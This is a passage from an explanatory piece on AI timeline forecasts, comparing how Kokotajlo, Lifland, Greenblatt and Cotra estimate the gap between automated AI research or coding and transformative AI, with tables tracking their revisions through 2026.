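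The numbers are consistent because the chances of long delays accumulate, as they did in his August 2025 forecast. For example, suppose parity will take 3, 5 or 9 years, each equally likely, and getting from parity to TED-AI will then take half a year, 2 years or 6 years, again equally likely and regardless of how long parity took. The median wait for parity is 5 years and the median takeoff is 2 years. Adding each possible wait to each possible takeoff gives nine equally likely totals:

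3.5, 5, 5.5, 7, **9**, 9.5, 11, 11, 15

The median wait for TED-AI is 9 years. That is 4 years after the median for parity, or twice the median takeoff.

Greenblatt's estimate is conditional on parity arriving before 2035. This shortens it further, because he expects early parity to go with a fast takeoff, so leaving out late parity removes many of the slow takeoffs. If parity came in mid-2028, he would expect an even shorter time from then to TED-AI.

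Lifland's forecasts from early 2026 show the same pattern.

| Forecaster | From | To | Difference between medians | Median time between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | AC | TED-AI | about 3 years | about 1.25 years |
| Lifland | AC | Superintelligence | about 4 years | 2 years |
| Greenblatt | AI R&D parity | TED-AI | about 3.5 years | about 1.75 years |

Greenblatt expects a somewhat longer takeoff than Lifland, going by the median time between events. Lifland's 1.25 years begin at AC, while Greenblatt's 1.75 years begin at parity, which Greenblatt thinks is harder to reach than AC. Greenblatt's time from full automation to TED-AI would be shorter than 1.75 years, since full automation comes after parity.

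These estimates are also closer to Cotra's "year or less" than they appear. Her period starts after AC, when AI automates AI research, but it ends with superintelligence too powerful to control, which probably comes after TED-AI. The forecasters' most likely lengths are about one to two years, and all of them allow for a much shorter or much longer window.

### Did the revisions change the gap?

The differences between medians are still useful for tracking how one forecaster's estimates change over time, as long as the milestones stay the same. The table lists the gap between each forecaster's medians for automation and TED-AI. It omits Cotra because she gave only "early 2030s" for TED-AI.

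| Date | Forecaster | Median for automation | Median for TED-AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | SC in 2028 | 2028 | less than a year |
| April 2025 | Lifland | SC in 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC in late 2029 | December 2030 | about 1 year |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AC in mid-2032 | January 2035 | 2.5 years |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC in mid-2028 | about mid-2029 | about 1 year |
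| April 2026 | Lifland | AC in mid-2030 | about mid-2033 | about 3 years |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | Parity in early 2031 | about mid-2034 | about 3.5 years |

Lifland's gap grew between April 2025 and January 2026 partly because he switched its starting point from SC to AC, which is easier to reach. In the December model, AC arrived around the end of 2030 and SC roughly a year later. Measured from SC, his January gap might have been about a year and a half, only half a year longer than in April.

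His April gap was also only a rough estimate. According to the AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts, he got his AGI median by simply adding a year to his SC median. The January gap also depended heavily on his judgement. The model's own medians were about five and a half years apart, and his adjustments to the two dates cut that gap by more than half.

Comparing the two models over the same span, from SC to superintelligence, removes the effect of the changed milestone. The probability of a takeoff at least as fast as April's median fell from 50% to 38%, before Lifland adjusted for a faster takeoff. So the work of 2025 widened his expected window, but much less than the raw dates suggest. For Kokotajlo, the switch from SC to AC could account for the whole change.

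In April 2026, both men moved their TED-AI dates about a year and a half earlier. Whether the gap between Lifland's AC and TED-AI dates changed depends on his previous AC date, which two sources report differently. The AI Futures Project had put it in mid-2032 in January, but the *Q1 2026 timelines update* gives early 2032 as the starting point for the revision. If early 2032 is right, he moved both dates by about the same amount and the gap stayed at three years; if mid-2032 is right, he moved AC two years earlier and the gap grew by half a year. Before the revision, he had also spoken of a three-year gap on AXRP, which fits the early-2032 date better.

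Kokotajlo's gap stayed at about a year. Small changes to his takeoff settings in April sped up his forecast slightly, but his main reasons for revising it concerned the period before AC.

The two men's medians for TED-AI were about four years apart in both January and April. In April their AC medians were two years apart, so about half of their disagreement over TED-AI comes from what happens after coding is automated. Better measurements of coding agents could settle when AC will arrive without resolving that half. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts for TED-AI weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.
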